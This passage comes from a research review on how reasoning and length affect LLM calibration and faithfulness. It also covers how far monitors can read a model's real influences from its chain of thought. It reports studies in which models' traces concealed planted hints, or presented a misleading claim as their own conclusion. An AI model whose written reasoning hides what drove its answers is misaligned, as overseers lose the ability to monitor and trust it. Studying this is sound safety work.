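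Better accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, yet GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

Yoon and colleagues also cut each trace at 11 points, from before its first token to its end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. In the reasoning models, calibration generally improved steadily along the trace, while accuracy on these recall questions changed little. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, one model answered Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence rose after a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell after Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again after the trace ruled him out.

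To find out what mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model to answer again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
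| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the whole trace lowered accuracy by 3 points but more than tripled the ECE. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would conclude that a very tight reasoning budget did little harm. Removing just the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE about as much, which supports the idea that testing other answers provides useful evidence. But that edit also left the model with a one-sided argument, which might make it overconfident regardless of the facts.

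*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that extending reasoning traces with budget forcing did not reliably improve calibration further. Even reasoning models rarely gave confidence below 55%, so they remained overconfident on hard questions. However, their stated confidence correlated more strongly with being right than that of ordinary models. They also used a finer scale, with 61% of their percentages being multiples of five, compared with 91% for ordinary models.

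### Predicting experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Models saw the statements without their labels and had to guess them. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

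| Thinking budget | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

As the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a second task, classifying how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

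The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the title suggests. Each figure is based on 300 statements and has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the best and worst budgets stand out partly by chance. Accuracy was the same with the largest budget as with no budget. The growing overestimate is more striking, especially because it appeared on both tasks.

But the task doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that labels a statement "high confidence" is predicting that climate scientists gave it that label, and the model could be very unsure of that prediction. Lacombe and colleagues never asked how sure it was. They found that some reasoning budgets made Gemini overrate the strength of scientific evidence, which matters to anyone asking about climate or health but doesn't conflict with Yoon and colleagues' results.

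The type of question can't fully explain the disagreement, because calibration also improved with reasoning on Yoon and colleagues' factual sets. Question type may still contribute, because recalling who came before Cleisthenes can rule out a wrong answer, whereas thinking about a climate statement may produce only reasons why it sounds plausible.

With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. The original reports print each label right after its statement, so the model may have just looked up the answers.

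*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) also argues that long reasoning causes overconfidence, based on 47 trick questions, but its figures don't support this. For the one model tested at several budgets, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two results contradict each other.

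### Agreement between wrong answers

Reasoning can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence while making agreement among its repeated answers a slightly worse guide to correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two sizes of Qwen3 answer each question eight times, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

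If repeated reasoning traces lead to the same mistake, their agreement looks like independent support but isn't. On four benchmarks combined, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without it for the smaller model, and 0.83 and 0.89 for the larger. The difference is modest and did not appear on every benchmark. The models still made fewer errors with reasoning on.

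### Trace length as a warning sign

Under the Bayesian account, a slow decision deserves less confidence. Similarly, a longer reasoning trace deserves less confidence when the model chooses its length. Devic and colleagues ranked answers by trace length, treating shorter traces as more confident, for six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. On average, length predicted correctness nearly as well as the model's stated confidence did. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on a hard graduate-level test to 0.81 on TriviaQA. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them worked best in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models.

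Harder questions produce both longer traces and more errors, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and errors. Among 10,000 mathematics questions grouped by difficulty, length still predicted errors within each group. The groups are rough because GPT-4o assigned the difficulty levels.

Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor signal of uncertainty in ordinary models and concluded that reasoning training makes it useful. Althoubi's results suggest that the type of question matters more than reasoning training. On open-ended mathematics problems, length was about as good a signal in four models or modes without reasoning (average AUROC 0.88) as in four with it (0.87). On multiple-choice questions, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across all eight. Length varies widely on mathematics problems, so it can better separate easy problems from hard ones.

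A fixed cutoff, such as distrusting any answer with more than 3,000 reasoning tokens, would be unreliable. In all eight of Althoubi's models and modes, length was a weaker signal on the other benchmarks than on the starting mathematics set. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups overlapped a good deal. A token cap also removes part of the signal. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, traces that would have run to 1,200 and 12,000 tokens end up the same length.

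Words of doubt in the trace predict errors less well than they seem to once length is taken into account. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, no better than chance, after Althoubi adjusted for length. Wang found more words of doubt in failed attempts at grid puzzles than in successful ones of the same length, but a second task showed no reliable difference. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers 15 models, reports that reasoning training makes models express uncertainty more often, but that these expressions often don't predict errors.

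### Doubt in a short visible answer

A brevity instruction may lead the model to leave out a hedge such as "possibly," though even a two-word answer has room for one. The reader then loses information about the model's confidence, even if the answer is unchanged.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers without a hedge, of which 54 are right, and 40 that begin with "possibly," of which 16 are right. A reader who has learned what the wording means trusts the first group at 90% and the second at 40%, with an ECE of zero. If a one-word limit removes every "possibly," the reader trusts all 100 answers at 90%, but only 70 are right, so the ECE rises to 0.20. A test that grades only the answers would miss this harm because the model's accuracy and hallucination ratio stay the same.

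Yoon and colleagues' edited traces indirectly suggest what happens when hedges disappear. Without phrases of doubt in its trace, the model became more overconfident but ranked its answers better, because it gave nearly all of them a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Those two numbers still separated the answers it was more sure of from the rest. One-word answers include no such number, so the same loss of hedges would leave readers unable to rank them by confidence.

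One-word answers may make a model's confidence easier to read for a developer who can see token probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might begin with "The," "It" or "Canberra," so the probability of the first token depends largely on phrasing. If the model must answer in one word, the main candidates are "Canberra" and "Sydney," and the probability better reflects what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) uses this idea to predict errors before the model answers. They report that it works particularly well when the question itself gives few clues that the model will err, such as a subject on which the model is generally weak. The method has limitations for long answers.

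The method may also work better for models that answer directly than for models that reason first. After a long trace, the answer token may mostly repeat a conclusion the model has already reached. Althoubi combined several signals to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. A high answer probability raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. The larger Qwen3 model did not show this reversal.

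Readers who cannot see token probabilities may use the length of the visible answer as a clue to its reliability, which could mislead them. A long explanation can look well researched even when it follows a long, uncertain reasoning trace. An experimenter could measure the effect on trust by showing people the same answers as a single word, as a word with a percentage, and with a paragraph of explanation, then asking how likely each is to be right. Comparing these estimates with the truth would give the readers' ECE and AUROC. If the paragraph raised their confidence equally for right and wrong answers, AUROC would stay the same, and the extra length would have made the answers more persuasive without helping readers spot errors.

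## Faithfulness to sources and of written reasoning

Researchers test the faithfulness of summaries and reasoning traces in different ways, because a reader can check a summary against its source but nobody can check a trace directly against the computation that produced the answer. Length also affects the two differently. Very short summaries tend to lose qualifiers and exceptions, while long ones can contain more unsupported claims, especially near the end. Training a model to reason briefly often makes its trace a worse guide to what it will do, but traces that happen to be longer don't reliably reveal more.

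### How shortening creates errors

The table gives four summaries, two at each of two lengths, of this invented sentence from a medical report: "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with mild insomnia, the drug shortened the time to fall asleep by 9 minutes on average, but not in patients aged 65 or over."

| Words | Summary | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | "In one trial, the drug slightly helped adults under 65 with mild insomnia." | Yes |
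| 13 | "The drug helped patients under 65 fall asleep 9 minutes sooner on average." | No, it merges two claims |
| 6 | "It helped some adults fall asleep." | Yes |
| 6 | "The drug helps people fall asleep." | No, it is too general |

The 9-minute average was for all patients. If a quarter of them were 65 or over and gained nothing, the average for the rest was 12 minutes. The merged claim still looks accurate because every part of it appears in the source.

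The last summary drops every qualifier and turns a result from one trial into a general rule. The other six-word summary avoids this error, so the length limit doesn't force it. But a 70-year-old reading that other summary wouldn't learn that the drug did nothing for people of that age. An evaluator who checks only whether the source supports each claim would still give that summary full marks.

### Overgeneralized summaries of science

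Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it left out the quantity in its subject ("patients" instead of "40% of patients"), described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them with a simple prompt, 65 of its summaries contained one. With a prompt to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. The three Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

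Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, and the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles.

The researchers didn't vary summary length, so the study doesn't show that brevity causes overgeneralization. Some of the changes they counted don't make a summary shorter. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" saves no space, and adding a recommendation takes extra words. They also defined overgeneralization broadly, without judging whether the evidence justified a general conclusion, so a generalized summary may be unfaithful to its source and still be true.

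Summaries can also remove signs of a speaker's doubt, so that a tentative medical remark reads like a firm claim. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty sometimes became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss.

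### Unsupported claims in longer summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) varied summary length directly in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*. Four models summarized documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, either in 100 to 200 words or at up to 30% of the document's length. Software split each summary into claims and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supported each one. The table shows two of the models' average scores for each fifth of the long summaries.

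| Model and document length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Scores fell toward the end of the summary for Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, and fell further in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral showed no steady decline. Even for Llama, the end of the summary accounts for only part of the problem. Deleting the last fifth of its summaries of 8,000-token documents would raise their average score only from 0.70 to 0.72.

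The decline doesn't seem to be normal for summaries, because scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered. Yang and colleagues suggest that most models rely more on their own earlier text as a summary grows. Mistral didn't show this shift, but a pattern across four models is weak evidence of a cause. Stronger evidence is that the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0 when Llama summarized a 7,000-token document in separate chunks and merged the results.

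The scoring may exaggerate the decline. Each claim's score comes from the single passage that supports it best, so a closing statement that correctly combines several passages could score poorly.

Limiting length can make summaries more faithful. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) tested models on tasks including Arabic summarization and report that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%. As with shorter biographies, some of that gain could come from the summaries making fewer claims.

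Other evidence on summary length is only correlational. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.75 between length and faithfulness in older models. *FaithBench* (2024) notes that models write summaries of different lengths, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between the models.

### What a shortened text leaves out

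A text can lose important information without gaining any false claims. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by deleting sentences from 300 paragraphs. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna judged whether possible answers to questions about each paragraph were correct. It was right 88% of the time with the full text, 76% with a random half of the sentences, and 68% with a random quarter. Rejecting every answer would score 56%, so keeping only a quarter of the sentences removed more than half of the accuracy gained from having the text.

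Choosing sentences to suit one known question helped only with that question. At a quarter of the original length, accuracy on the known question was 77%, compared with 67% after random deletion. On the other questions, accuracy was 67% with chosen sentences and 68% after random deletion. In one paragraph about Pushkin, the two sentences needed for a question about his early success were faithful to the source but did not mention his transfer from the capital in 1820, so they could not help someone asking about it.

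Accuracy also depends on how the text is shortened. On the other questions, it was 81% with LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes individual words and tends to drop function words first, and 68% with random sentence deletion at the same number of tokens. These experiments mostly test deletion, so they measure the effect of omissions but not the new errors a model might introduce by rewriting.

Automatic faithfulness scores can miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a model that judges AI-written clinical notes. The judge's instructions said "omissions are NOT errors," and deleting that line didn't help. With an explicit instruction to report omissions, the judge scored 0.556 on detecting them, little better than chance, compared with 0.89 on content that was present. A short summary could therefore earn a high score from such a judge by leaving out difficult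 details.

### Cutting a reasoning trace short

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by checking whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer based on what remained. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

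If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the model had probably reached it before writing the rest. The remaining text may still be an accurate explanation, just as a person can know that 3 × 4 is 12 before explaining why. The traces in this study averaged only four sentences, so the results are weak evidence about modern traces of thousands of tokens.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran similar tests on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each trace, they made the model answer immediately and also used a probe, a small program, to predict its final answer from its hidden states. They compared both results with the judgment of another language model that read only the text so far.

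On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the forced answers and the probe were often right from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, the text lagged much less. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

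A long trace on a recall question can therefore make a model look undecided after it has effectively chosen its answer. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. But backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflected real changes of mind.

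*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that steps after roughly the first 70% to 85% of a trace had little influence on the answer, or a harmful one. Its traces had at most 16 steps.

### Planting a hint

Another test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer.

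That finding is correlational, because the length of each trace was left to the model. It doesn't show that shortening a trace would make it more faithful. It may take more words to justify an answer without mentioning the real reason for it, or harder questions may lead to both longer traces and more omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates depend partly on how an evaluator decides what counts as acknowledgment. Three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

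Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined the trace and the visible answer separately in 10,506 responses that followed a misleading hint.

| Where the hint was mentioned | Share of responses | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% | 4,832 |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 4,276 |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% | not reported |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 |

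Trace length made almost no practical difference. The form of the visible answer seems to have mattered more, since many answers were a single letter, with no room to mention a hint. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 visible answers mentioned a hint, although 93% of its traces did.

These figures may overstate the gap between traces and answers. Young searched for words such as "source," "pattern" and "evaluation." These words can appear for unrelated reasons, and a trace of thousands of tokens is more likely to contain them than a short answer is.

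### Traces after training for brevity

The most direct evidence on shorter traces comes from *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They used three methods to train three open models to reason briefly: a length cap during training, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They ran the target-length method with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings per model and 15 in all.

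To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its trace for the original question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

Faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace)/(1 − accuracy without trace)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The model's consistency limits the score. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, no prediction method can be right more often than that, so the highest possible score is 67%. If consistency drops to 85%, the maximum is 50%.

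Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows three contrasting results.

| Model and training method | Reduction in trace length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for shorter responses | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for shorter responses | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

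The main cause was that the trained models answered less consistently. Across the settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but at only 0.46 with the change in trace length. When Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records, for example, the model named glucose as the main factor in its trace both before and after training with a 1,000-token target. But its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, so knowing that factor helped much less in predicting its answers.

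Lewis-Lim and colleagues separately measured monitorability, meaning whether another model could tell from the trace alone that something had influenced the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed influences and false alarms. When the influence was a user's opinions, which a short trace has room to mention, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter.

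Misleading sentences in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular diagnosis, were harder to detect after heavy shortening. With the 512-token target, scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The three targets give unusually direct evidence about length because they are different instructions to the same trained model. Qwen3-4B's score fell as the target became shorter.

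The number of tokens alone predicted the score poorly. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than a Qwen3-8B version trained with a cap, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the Qwen version. The drop in score depended more on how much a model's traces had shrunk from their original length.

Some shortened traces left out the misleading sentence. For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that followed the sentence while appearing to ignore it rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself.

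Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks.

A length penalty doesn't necessarily remove the least useful text. In a coding test in *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026), a length penalty shortened reasoning traces by 8%, but the share flagged as padding an answer the model had already reached rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. With only 131 problems, chance could explain the increase, and a separate judge found no difference in padding. Training that targeted the padding cut the flagged share to 7.6%. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a model trained to write reasoning that other models could follow also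 produced shorter, more direct traces, so brevity and faithfulness can improve together.

### Faithful traces and true answers

A faithful reasoning trace can be short and end in a false answer. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write, "Sydney is the city I associate most with Australia, so I'll say Sydney." This trace is faithful if that association produced the answer.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound written reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that solved school mathematics problems correctly after writing invalid derivations. Their accuracy collapsed on large problems, which suggests that they needed written steps there. But a reader who followed the invalid derivations would still have learned the wrong method.

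A reasoning trace can be useful without revealing the model's internal computation. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor could tell whether an authority's hint had changed an answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another, on software security flaws, the researchers found internal signals that influenced the model, but a monitor did no better than always choosing the most common label.

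Many readers never see the full trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A summarized trace must be faithful in both senses: the trace must reflect what led to the answer, and the summary must reflect the trace. For example, if the trace mentions an influential hint 80% of the time and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions, a reader who sees only the summary learns of the hint 56% of the time.
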